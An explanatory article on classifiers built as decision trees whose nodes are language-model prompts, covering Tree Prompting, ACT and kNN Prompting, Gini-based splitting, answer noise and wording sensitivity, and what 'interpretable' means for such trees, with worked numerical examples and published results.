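# Decision trees and symbolic programs whose nodes are language-model prompts

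## Background: decision trees, prompts and what it means to inspect a classifier

A classifier is a procedure that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate mail". A decision tree is a classifier made of branching tests. Each test sends the input down one of its branches, until the input reaches a leaf, the end of a path, which carries a label. Since 2023 several research groups have built trees in which each test is a piece of text, often a plain English question, that a language model answers about the input. Labelled examples determine the arrangement of the tests and, in some designs, their wording.

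*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Its method, the Agentic Classification Tree, comes from a group at the insurer AXA and several universities. The input is a patient's own account of their symptoms, and the output is either tuberculosis (TB) or not. In the data behind the tree, every patient without TB has allergic sinusitis, so the task is much narrower than the labels suggest.

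The tree has five yes/no questions and six leaves. The question at the root, the top of the tree, is "Does this example involve coughing up blood or weight loss?" One patient reports coughing blood, a heavy pain in the left temple, skin lesions, congestion and fatigue bad enough to interfere with daily activities, so the answer is yes. The next question is whether the patient coughs up blood together with fever or intense fatigue. The answer is yes again, which leads to a leaf marked TB, and the other three questions are never asked. Another patient describes a fever, a runny nose, a sore throat, rashes and loss of appetite, but mentions neither blood nor weight loss, so the answer at the root is no. The questions on that branch concern fever with swollen lymph nodes and an itchy or runny nose, and this patient's answers lead to a leaf marked Not TB.

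Those are the answers a human reader would give. When the classifier runs, a language model answers the questions one at a time, and it can get one wrong.

### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to the model. At each branching point of the tuberculosis tree, the program sends the question and the patient's account. The question is called the node prompt, and the model that responds is called the answering model.

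Two kinds of prompt are common in classification. An instruction prompt states the task in words, for instance by asking whether a review is favourable. A few-shot prompt shows the model a handful of inputs with their correct labels, then a new input for the model to label by continuing the pattern. Both kinds leave the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on labelled examples of the task.

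In *Tree Prompting*, Morris, Singh and colleagues (2023) addressed a gap between these options. Large models are hard to fine-tune, and many are available only through a paid interface that gives no access to the weights. A few-shot prompt can hold only as many examples as fit in the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Someone with thousands of labelled examples therefore has no obvious way to use most of them. Morris and colleagues proposed using those examples to choose prompts and arrange them in a tree, leaving the model unchanged. Context length is less of a constraint today than in 2023 because newer models accept far longer inputs, but models behind an interface are still hard to fine-tune.

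### How CART grows a tree

The classic algorithm for learning a decision tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It begins with all the training examples in one group at the root and looks for the test that best separates the labels. Its usual yardstick is Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared class shares:

Gini(D) = 1 − Σ pₖ²

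Here D is a group of examples and pₖ is the share of class k within it. A group with a single label has an impurity of 0. With two classes the worst case is an even mix, at 0.5. A test divides D into two groups, D₁ and D₂, and this division is the split. Its score is the average impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

δ = (n₁/n) · Gini(D₁) + (n₂/n) · Gini(D₂)

A set of 100 texts, 50 positive and 50 negative, has an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50. Suppose the answer to a question is yes for 40 of the positives and 10 of the negatives. The "yes" group has class shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so its impurity is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The "no" group has 10 positives and 40 negatives, so its impurity is also 0.32. The weighted average impurity after the split is therefore 0.32, down from 0.50.

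Now suppose a second question gets a yes for 20 positives and no negatives. Its "yes" group is pure, but the remaining 30 positives and 50 negatives have an impurity of about 0.47, so the weighted score is 0.375. CART chooses the first question, even though the second produces no false positives.

The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Among the 50 texts that drew a yes, a further question might split off 9 of the 10 negatives along with 2 positives, lowering that group's impurity from 0.32 to about 0.10. The texts that drew a no can get a different question, because the next test in a tree depends on the answers so far, unlike in a fixed questionnaire.

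The search is greedy, meaning that CART takes the best split available at each node and never revises it. It can therefore miss a good tree. Suppose a text is positive if it has exactly one of two properties and negative otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either property alone leaves the impurity at 0.50, so neither question appears useful, although asking both in sequence would sort the texts perfectly.

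A branch stops growing when its group has only one label, when no test lowers the impurity, or when it reaches a limit set by the user, such as a maximum depth (the number of tests on the longest path) or a minimum group size. The node then becomes a leaf and takes the majority label of its training examples. The limits exist because a tree that keeps growing ends up fitting accidents of its training data. Grari and colleagues ran CART on 1,994 of the patient accounts, using tests on the weights of individual words, and checked the trees on 997 others. From depth 3 to depth 10, accuracy on the training accounts rose from 82.4% to 94.1%. On the other 997, it peaked at 85.5% at depth 7 and fell to 83.5% by depth 10.

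### Where the tests come from

Every test in CART uses a feature, which is a column of data that someone filled in before training, such as age, blood pressure or the number of late payments. For a numerical column, the algorithm tries each possible cut-off. A paragraph in a patient's own words has no such columns. A photograph has only the brightness of its pixels, and a cut-off on any one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows.

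The usual workaround for text is to turn words into columns. TF-IDF, the scheme behind the accuracy figures above, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and less weight the more texts contain it. CART can split on these weights, but the resulting tests are hard to interpret. Grari and colleagues found trees that branched on words like "our" and "any". The weights also ignore context, so a word gets the same weight whether or not a negation precedes it. On film reviews, the best tree of this kind classified 66.8% of the test set correctly, while four language models using a single prompt without examples averaged 94.1%. The order reversed on a smaller, balanced sample of the tuberculosis accounts, where the tree scored 78.8% and the single prompt 62.3%. This is plausibly because the label there depends on the mention of particular symptoms.

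A prompt can supply the missing column. Morris and colleagues define the value of feature φᵢ for a text x by running prompt i on x and mapping the model's response to one of two values, using a rule called the verbalizer. "Coughs up blood" then becomes a column of ones and zeros, which CART can use like any other column.

This should arguably help accuracy as well as legibility. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the common belief that a more accurate model must be less interpretable. Her 2018 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* observes that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data come as naturally meaningful features. Raw text doesn't come with such features. If a language model can extract them, a simple tree on top of them may be enough, but this depends on how accurate the model's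 answers are.

Unlike ordinary CART, a tree of prompts needs a language-model call for each test. A full tree of depth D contains 2ᴰ − 1 questions, but classifying one text uses at most D of them, so it takes fairly few calls even when the tree is large. The search for tests also differs. CART can try every cut-off in every column, but it is impossible to try every question that could be written in English, so a person or a program has to propose candidates.

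### Three senses of "interpretable"

Besides accuracy, the main argument for a tree over a single prompt is that people can inspect it. Grari and colleagues want the person affected by a decision to be able to contest it by disputing the conditions behind it. For example, a patient could object that they never coughed up blood. The word "interpretable" covers more than this and is often used loosely. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) take it to mean that a system can be explained to people in terms they understand, and they object that much of the evidence for interpretability amounts to knowing it when one sees it. The word is used for at least three separate properties, and a tree of prompts can have one without the others.

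One is that a person can simulate the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers a model fully understood if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for a single prediction, because a tree can have many nodes but short paths. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly distinguish global interpretability, which concerns a model's general patterns, from local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision. In the example above, a local reading of the first patient's path covers two questions, while a global reading of the tree covers all five.

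A large decision tree can be hard to inspect. Lipton denies that decision trees are inherently interpretable and points out that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still keep trees small for this reason; for example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models sorted by Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its decision trees.

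The harder problem for a tree of prompts is deciding what counts as a calculation. A person can answer the five questions about a patient and reach a leaf, but cannot step through the arithmetic inside the language model, so the tree fails Lipton's strict definition at its first node. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a more lenient test, forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A tree of prompts could pass that test, provided that people and the answering model mostly agree on the answers. Experiments are needed to measure that agreement, because inspecting the tree does not reveal it.

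Another property is that each part of the model has a stated meaning. Lipton calls this decomposability and gives the example of a tree node with the plain-text description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A node that is an English question meets this requirement almost by definition, but a few-shot prompt does not, because it lists labeled sample texts without stating what it tests for. Morris and colleagues concede that trees of few-shot prompts are hard to interpret, and suggest using instructions written by people or found by a search instead.

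Even a clear question can mislead someone who reads it without the rest of the tree. Lipton gives a similar warning about linear models, where the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. One node of the tuberculosis tree has a question about severe pain with shortness of breath or unusual swelling, and a "no" leads to Not TB. That node applies only to patients who have already reported blood or weight loss and who don't have blood together with fever or fatigue, so it would be wrong as a general rule about pain and tuberculosis.

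The last property, and the hardest for these classifiers to satisfy, is that the stated meaning actually determines the output. Rudin argues that this can fail when people explain an opaque model by fitting a second, simpler model to its predictions. The second model may agree with the first on almost every input and still rely on different features. In her example, a system predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an "explanation" that cites race could reproduce the predictions quite well while misdescribing how the system makes them. Rudin argues that inherently interpretable models avoid this problem because the model itself serves as the explanation.

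A tree of prompts meets Rudin's criterion only in part. Its routing is faithful by construction, because the answers alone determine the label, but the answers come from a black box. A model may return "yes" to a question about coughing up blood because the account mentions blood or because the patient sounds very ill, and the wording of the question doesn't show which. As a description of the model's computation, the question is much like Rudin's second model as a description of the first. It may fit the outputs without matching their cause. One could probe this by deleting only the mention of blood from an account and checking whether the answer changes.

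Papers on trees of prompts tend to base their claims of interpretability on the tree structure. Grari and colleagues define interpretability in terms of explicit decision paths, and Morris and colleagues call it a practical benefit of decision trees. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this is evaluation by proxy, which uses no human subjects and assumes that earlier studies have shown the model class to be understandable. That assumption may be fair for trees that split on blood pressure and age, but results about ordinary trees do not automatically carry over to trees whose nodes contain a language model.

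### What each design learns

The main designs differ in how much they learn from the training data. The basic form of Tree Prompting learns only the tree's structure. The user fixes a prompt pool in advance, consisting of either random few-shot prompts or human-written instructions, and CART selects a prompt from it for each node. A variant searches for new prompts at each node.

ACT learns the questions along with the structure. A language model, the writing model, drafts a question for each node and revises it using the impurity and the examples that were sent the wrong way. LLM-symbolic programs, which appeared in 2024 and were published in 2025, learn rules as well as structure. Each program is a tree built from two operations, calling a prompted model and branching on its output. The prompts contain plain-language rules that training extracts from the labelled examples.

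## How one node turns a model's answer into a branch

At the root of the tuberculosis tree, the answering model receives the patient's account and the question about coughing up blood or weight loss. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) comes next. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.55, "No" gets 0.25 and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The verbalizer compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and returns yes, so the program follows the yes branch. The next node repeats the procedure with its own prompt and the same account. In Tree Prompting, the first answer determines which prompt comes next but is not included in that prompt.

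The verbalizer discards much of the information in the model's output. An account that gets 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "No" takes the same branch as the one above, although its probabilities are much less evenly split.

### Choosing the answer words

Morris and colleagues tried two sets of answer words: the class names, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and "Yes" and "No". With class names, the model has to guess the final label at every node, whereas "Yes" and "No" also suit questions about something else. One of their trees for film reviews has a node that tests whether cell phones play a significant part in the film. "Yes" and "No" also work when the class names mean nothing to a reader, for example when the classes are texts generated with different software settings.

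Their comparison used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and allowed at most five calls per text on average. Of the four datasets, MR, IMDB and SST2 contain film reviews with two possible labels, and FPB contains sentences from financial news with three possible labels. The first three rows below come from that comparison, and the last comes from another experiment in the same paper that used more prompts.

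| Prompts and verbalizer | FPB | MR | IMDB | SST2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, Yes/No, one tree, 5 calls | 64.4 | 79.4 | 68.6 | 77.2 | 72.4 |
| Few-shot, class names, one tree, 5 calls | 74.2 | 73.4 | 65.7 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| Instructions, class names, one tree, 5 calls | 80.9 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 86.6 |
| Instructions, class names, boosted trees, up to 40 prompts | 71.4 | 77.5 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 78.9 |

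On average the answer words hardly mattered, with 72.4% for Yes/No and 73.4% for class names. But class names scored almost 10 points higher on FPB and 6 points lower on MR. The FPB gap is unsurprising because FPB has three classes and Yes/No provides only two answers. The differences on film reviews have no obvious cause.

With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, trees using the generic words sometimes scored close to chance, because a tree cannot recover information that the answers do not contain. On SST2 with five-shot prompts, the tree scored 0.97 with class names and 0.58 with Yes/No, where chance is 0.5. Two ensembles, which combine the answers of several prompts without branching, also scored 0.58 with Yes/No.

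The source of the prompts made a much larger difference. Replacing few-shot prompts with instructions raised the tree's average from 73.4% to 86.6%, but most of this gain had little to do with the tree. The same change raised the better of the two ensembles from 66.6% to 85.1%, so the tree's lead shrank from 6.8 points to 1.5. Instructions are not always better, however. With GPT-J, few-shot prompts with class names scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on the three film-review datasets, while instructions scored lower on each, between 0.88 and 0.95. A very small model may be poor at learning a task from a few examples.

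### A conflict between two tables

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Both are for GPT-2 Small with instruction prompts and class names. The last row has the larger budget and uses boosted trees, a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It scores lower than a single tree with five calls on every dataset, by 7.7 points on average, when it should do at least as well.

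A possible explanation is that the five-call figures are ROC AUC, although the main text calls them accuracy. The appendix repeats them, rounded to two decimals, under the label ROC AUC. With two classes, ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and it is often higher than accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly. A separate chart in the appendix supports this reading. It shows an ROC AUC of 0.83 for trees of instruction prompts on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, averaged over SST2, MR, FPB and a dataset of emotions in tweets. The appendix rows for those four datasets also average 0.83.

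So 86.6 is probably an ROC AUC and 78.9 an accuracy. Morris and colleagues kept the same numbers and captions in the version published at EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, so the conflict remains there. The first three rows can still be compared with one another, but the 86.6% should not be compared with accuracy figures from other experiments.

### When an interface hides the probabilities

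Some interfaces don't provide token probabilities. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the models for which they were unavailable. The program can instead let the model write its answer and search that answer for one of the expected words. Large models mostly keep to the labels in a few-shot prompt, but the program still needs a rule for replies that contain neither word, or both. It could ask again or send the input down a default branch.

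Word matching also leaves no way to adjust the cut-off. With probabilities, a program can count "Yes" at 0.40 as a yes if the model is known to be biased towards "No". One way to measure this bias is to run the prompt on an input without content, such as "N/A". If that yields 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.70 for "No", then a patient's account that yields 0.40 and 0.60 has shifted the model towards "Yes", even though "No" is still more likely.

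This correction does not always improve accuracy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *kNN Prompting*, using few-shot prompts on six datasets with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. With two labelled examples per class, it raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 65.1%. With sixteen, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 67.2%.

### Two branches or one for each label

If a prompt asks which of six emotions a tweet expresses, its node could have six branches. Morris and colleagues, however, use only binary trees. In one experiment where a feature can take several class labels, they turn it into yes/no columns, one for each class. A node can then test whether the predicted label was "anger", with "anger" taking one branch and all other predictions taking the other.

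The multiway design gets more information from each call but divides the training data quickly. With 600 tweets, a six-way split leaves 100 per branch on average, and a second one leaves fewer than 17. Two levels of binary splits leave 150. Small groups make it harder to choose the next prompt reliably, because a question can appear useful by chance. The binary design keeps the groups larger but needs a deeper tree. The extra depth does not always require extra calls, because a program that stores the predicted label can test it again lower in the tree without calling the model. Branching on the label also gives each child node a specific guess to check, and LLM-symbolic programs use child nodes to correct their parents in this way.

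### Comparing whole distributions

kNN Prompting, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced, does without answer words. It divides the labelled examples into a small set of demonstrations, which go into a few-shot prompt, and a larger anchor set. The program runs the prompt once on every anchor and stores the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary along with the anchor's true label. For a new text, it runs the same prompt and looks for the anchors with the most similar probabilities. The three nearest anchors then vote on the label.

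The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability of token v for the new text, q(v) is its probability for an anchor, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Xu and colleagues describe a text about a novelist whose correct label is "artist". Standard prompting tends to produce "book", because the text mentions books. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "book", "artist" and "novel", and the new text gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. An anchor about another novelist has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and an anchor about an actual book has 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The new text's divergence is about 0.01 from the first anchor and 0.23 from the second. "Book" is the most probable word in all three, but the nearest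 anchor has the true label "artist", so the new text gets the right label. A consistent bias does little harm here because it affects the anchors as well.

Using the whole vocabulary also captures probability that the model splits among words with the same meaning. A model may give "great" some of the probability that would otherwise go to "positive", and a verbalizer that reads only "positive" misses it. With sixteen examples per class, kNN Prompting averaged 78.8% on the six datasets, compared with 73.7% when Xu and colleagues kept only the label words' probabilities. Most of the difference came from two datasets, and on SST2 the restricted version was slightly better.

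Morris and colleagues used the label predicted by kNN Prompting as a feature for CART and compared the resulting trees with kNN Prompting alone on ten datasets. The trees averaged 82.1% and kNN Prompting 81.6%. Without SST2, where the tree scored 90.3% against 85.5%, the two averages are within a tenth of a point of each other. Four column headings in the published table appear to be in the wrong order. According to the paper's list of datasets, the training-set sizes under SUBJ, MPQA, RTE and TREC belong to RTE, TREC, SUBJ and MPQA respectively. The paper's text also names TREC as one of three datasets where the tree did worse, but the table shows that loss under MPQA.

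These features need the full distribution, so they can't be used with an interface that returns only text. They are also harder to interpret than a question, because the branch depends on which stored examples are closest. A person can look up those examples, but the node has no written description of what it tests.

### What wrong answers do to a split

Some answers will be wrong with any verbalizer. If a question divides a balanced set of texts into two equal groups, with a share of positives of ½ + a in the "yes" group and ½ − a in the "no" group, each group has a Gini impurity of ½ − 2a². The impurity before the split was ½, so the split reduces it by 2a². The first question in the earlier example got a yes for 40 of 50 positives and 10 of 50 negatives, so a = 0.3 and the reduction is 0.18.

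Now let a fraction e of the answers flip at random. The new "yes" group contains a share 1 − e of the texts that belong there and a share e of those that don't, so its share of positives is

(1 − e)(½ + a) + e(½ − a) = ½ + (1 − 2e)a

Errors multiply the distance from an even mix by 1 − 2e. The reduction in impurity depends on the square of that distance, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With 10% errors, the "yes" group holds 37 positive and 13 negative texts instead of 40 and 10, and the reduction falls to 64% of its original value, from 0.18 to 0.115. With 25% errors, only a quarter of the reduction is left, and with 50% errors the question is useless.

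The noise can also change which question CART selects. In the earlier example, CART preferred the first question to the second, which reduces impurity by only 0.125. But if the model gets 10% of its answers to the first question wrong and answers the second perfectly, CART selects the second. CART therefore favours questions that the model answers accurately, even when a different question would reduce impurity more if a careful human reader answered it.

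Real errors aren't always random, and some help. If a model answers yes to the question about blood whenever a patient sounds very ill, and most of the very ill patients have tuberculosis, its wrong answers make the groups purer and the tree more accurate.

### Wrong turns on the way to a leaf

A text reaches its intended leaf only if every answer on its path is right. If each node is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting every answer right is 86% over three nodes (0.95³) and 66% over eight (0.95⁸). For 95% of texts to get through eight nodes without an error, each node would have to be right 99.4% of the time.

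Independence is a strong assumption. If the same 5% of texts caused all the errors at every node, 95% of paths would be correct at any depth. At the opposite extreme, where no text causes more than one error, only 60% of paths over eight nodes would be correct.

The final labels can be more accurate than the paths. A tree with two labels usually has several leaves for each, so a text can follow a wrong branch and still reach the right label. If half of all incorrect paths did so, a sequence of eight nodes, each 95% accurate, would give the correct path for 66% of texts and the correct label for 83%.

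The other reason is that the answering model's own answers sorted the training examples that determine each leaf's label. If the model treats every nosebleed as coughing up blood, the training accounts that mention nosebleeds all go down the wrong branch. If most of those patients have sinusitis, CART can split them off or label their leaf Not TB, and a new patient with a nosebleed then gets the right diagnosis despite the wrong answer. This works only for mistakes that the model repeats, and only while the answering model stays the same, because another model may answer the question differently. It also doesn't help a patient who wants to contest the decision, since the recorded path would still include a symptom they never had.

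### How much the answers change

The least demanding test of stability is to send the same prompt twice. The result depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had models judge the quality of texts, running fixed prompts five times on 100 samples per model. With the temperature close to zero, 89.8% of the judgments were identical, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39. A program that reads the probabilities directly avoids this sampling noise, while one that matches words should keep the temperature low.

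Rewording a question usually changes more answers than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on seven equivalent wordings of each question, with five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. On one set of factual questions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Answers disagreed more across wordings than across repeated samples in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Without random sampling, answers differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases across repeated runs and in up to 16.4% across wordings.

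If each answer flips independently with probability e, two answers to a repeated question disagree with probability D = 2e(1 − e). The fraction of a split's impurity reduction that remains is (1 − 2e)², which equals 1 − 2D, so a disagreement rate of 6.6% would leave 87% of the reduction. This is only a rough guide, because Faghih and colleagues scored whether full answers were correct and did not study yes/no questions specifically.

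A finished tree always sends the same wording, so the sensitivity shown in the rewording figures adds no noise when the tree runs. But the branch depends on a question's wording as well as its meaning, so editing a question for clarity may send some texts down a different branch.

Two studies measured how rewording a prompt affects classification. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three paraphrases of the prompt reproduced the original label for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the tasks. The sample had equal numbers of tasks from every level of exposure, so it may contain more borderline cases than a typical sample. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tried 20 equivalent prompts on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, which Morris and colleagues also used. The rate of agreement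 varied widely between pairs of prompts, with a standard deviation above 0.1.

Subasic and colleagues found worse results, including on yes/no questions very similar to node prompts. One wording asks whether a chatbot's response is understandable, and another asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Across five wordings per task, the paper's text reports an average kappa of 0.24, but its table of results averages 0.40. The four yes/no judgments in the table averaged between 0.26 and 0.39. Human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80, far above either overall figure for the models. The models were more consistent on concrete tasks, averaging 0.69 when judging whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence, against 0.26 when judging the overall quality of a dialogue. This suggests that a node about a reported symptom will be more stable than a node about tone, although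 nobody has tested this on the trees themselves.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording. According to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered nearly all rephrasings of a question with the same word, while the weaker Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even mix. Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem, but they measured how much GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agree on the same tasks, which is little evidence of whether GPT-5.1 changes its answer when the wording changes.

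### Leaning towards one answer

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that recasting questions in yes/no form significantly changed models' responses in English, German and Polish. People tend to agree with survey questions, but the models leaned towards "No" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction varies by model, with some current models leaning strongly towards "Yes" and others strongly towards "No".

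A model that says "No" too often may fail to recognise the right cases, or it may recognise them but require too much evidence before saying yes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, distinguished these causes in 44 open models by asking whether a tool would help in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, they could reliably estimate how much evidence 21 of the models required, and 18 of those said yes less often than the facts warranted. Reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, showed that 4 of 16 models were reluctant largely because they favoured the word "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after a correction for that preference. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned towards yes and the other towards no, so updating the model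 that answers a node's question could send many texts down a different branch.

Suppose the model in the earlier example misses half of the 50 texts that deserve a yes, in the same proportion for both labels, and never wrongly answers yes. The "yes" group shrinks to 20 positives and 5 negatives, and the reduction in impurity drops from 0.18 to 0.06. If the probabilities still rank the texts correctly, lowering the cut-off for "Yes" restores the original split. Word matching has no cut-off to adjust, so the question would have to change.

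Some of the instability comes from the texts and the questions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three trained human coders apply the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, with one yes/no classification per study. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the humans. This pattern suggests that errors are not random flips, and it makes it plausible that a few ambiguous texts cause many of the wrong turns in a tree. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, the humans agreed more with each other and with the models.

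## Tree Prompting: fitting a tree to a pool of prompts

The basic form of Tree Prompting, as Morris and colleagues describe it, has four steps.

1. The program draws a few labelled examples at random from the training set, alternating between the classes, to make one few-shot prompt. It repeats the draw until the prompt pool is full.
2. It runs every prompt on every training text, and the verbalizer turns each response into a yes or a no. The result is a table with a row for each text and a column for each prompt.
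3. CART fits a tree to the table.
4. To classify a new text, the program runs only the prompts on its path from the root to a leaf, one at a time.

With 40 prompts and 1,000 training texts, the second step takes 40,000 model calls. CART then fits the tree from the table without any more calls.

The random draws follow bagging, which Leo Breiman published in 1996. Bagging trains a separate model on each of many random samples of the training data and combines their predictions by vote. Here each few-shot prompt takes the place of a model trained on one very small sample. Because the samples differ, the prompts tend to make different mistakes, so one can make up for another. CART then picks a few of the prompts and puts them in the tree, whereas bagging uses the votes of all its models.

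When the pool consists of human-written instructions instead, the other steps stay the same. Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions to get more variety.

### A case with four prompts and eight texts

Suppose the training set has eight film reviews, four positive and four negative, and the pool has four prompts, A to D. A "yes" means the model labels the review positive. The second step might produce this table.

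| Review | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | positive | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | positive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | positive | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | negative | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | negative | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | negative | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | negative | no | no | no | no |

Before any split, the Gini impurity is 0.5. Prompt A puts three positives and one negative in its "yes" group and one positive and three negatives in its "no" group, which lowers the weighted impurity to 0.375. Each of the other three prompts lowers it only to 0.467, so CART places A at the root.

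The "yes" branch now holds reviews 1, 2, 3 and 5. Prompt B gets a yes for the three positives and a no for review 5. The "no" branch holds reviews 4, 6, 7 and 8. Prompt C picks out review 4, the only positive in that branch. The finished tree has three nodes and labels all eight reviews correctly. Classifying a new review takes two calls, first to A and then to either B or C.

No prompt does this well alone. A gets six of the eight reviews right, and the others get five each. A majority vote of all four prompts also gets only six right, because it misclassifies review 4 as negative and review 5 as positive, and it needs four calls instead of two. B is a poor classifier overall but is reliable on the reviews where A's answer is yes. The tree uses B only on those reviews, while a vote gives it the same weight on every review. The tree doesn't use D because D agrees with A on seven of the eight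 reviews and adds almost nothing.

The Python package that Morris and colleagues released includes a real example of about this size. It uses GPT-2, 100 training reviews and five handwritten prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "The acting in the movie was". The program compares the endings "Positive" and "Negative". The tree classified 70% of 100 new reviews correctly, while the prompts used separately scored 65%, 56%, 51%, 50% and 50%. With only 100 reviews, the five-point gap between the tree and the best prompt could easily be due to chance. The package also seems to record the single-prompt scores during fitting. If so, they come from the training reviews and are not quite comparable with the tree's score on new reviews.

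### Boosted trees

Morris and colleagues combined many small trees by gradient boosting so that more of the prompts in the pool would be used on each text. They kept the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn, which are 100 trees with at most three tests on any path.

With two labels, the ensemble keeps a running score F for each text and converts it into a probability p that the text is positive:

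p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

Each new tree h fits the errors that remain, and the program adds a tenth of its output to the score:

F_new(x) = F_old(x) + 0.1 · h(x)

For the eight reviews, every score starts at 0 and every probability at 0.5. The first tree can separate the labels, and the usual formula gives its positive leaves a value of 2. The score of a positive review rises to 0.2 and its probability to 0.55. The second tree then fits an error of 0.45 instead of 0.5, and later trees continue in the same way. Each tree changes the score only slightly, so a wrong answer at one node affects the prediction less than it would if there were only one tree.

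Training the ensemble takes no more model calls than training one tree, because all 100 trees use the same already-filled table. This applies only to a fixed pool, since a method that searches for new prompts at each node would have to fill in new columns.

The ensemble runs each text through 100 trees with up to three tests in each, for a maximum of 300 tests. Many of these tests repeat a prompt, and the program can reuse the earlier answer, so the number of calls cannot exceed the size of the pool. In the main experiment, with a limit of 40 calls, the ensembles averaged between 32 and 36 calls per text, and single trees between 6 and 9. However, the program can send all of an ensemble's prompts at once, while with a single tree it has to wait for each answer before choosing the next prompt.

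### The 2023 experiment

Morris and colleagues tested the method on 13 text-classification datasets. Seven have two labels and include film reviews, product reviews and pairs of sentences classified by whether one follows from the other. The other six have between 3 and 14 labels and include news topics, emotions in tweets and encyclopedia entries sorted by type. Training sets range from 250 to 120,000 texts. The models, all small even by 2023 standards, range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

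The experiment compared trees with a single few-shot prompt, a greedy ensemble of prompts, and boosting with AdaBoost. The greedy ensemble adds prompts in order of their accuracy on held-out parts of the training data. AdaBoost gives more weight to the training texts that earlier prompts got wrong, then adds the prompt that does best on the reweighted texts. No method could use more than 40 calls per text. The table shows average accuracy over the 13 datasets and leaves out GPT-2 XL, whose published results contain an error.

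| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One few-shot prompt (1 call) | 45.6 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| Greedy ensemble (40 calls) | 57.8 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| Boosting (40 calls) | 62.9 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| One tree | 66.7 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Boosted trees | 68.3 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| *Calls, one tree* | 8.8 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
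| *Calls, boosted trees* | 32.6 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 35.4 |

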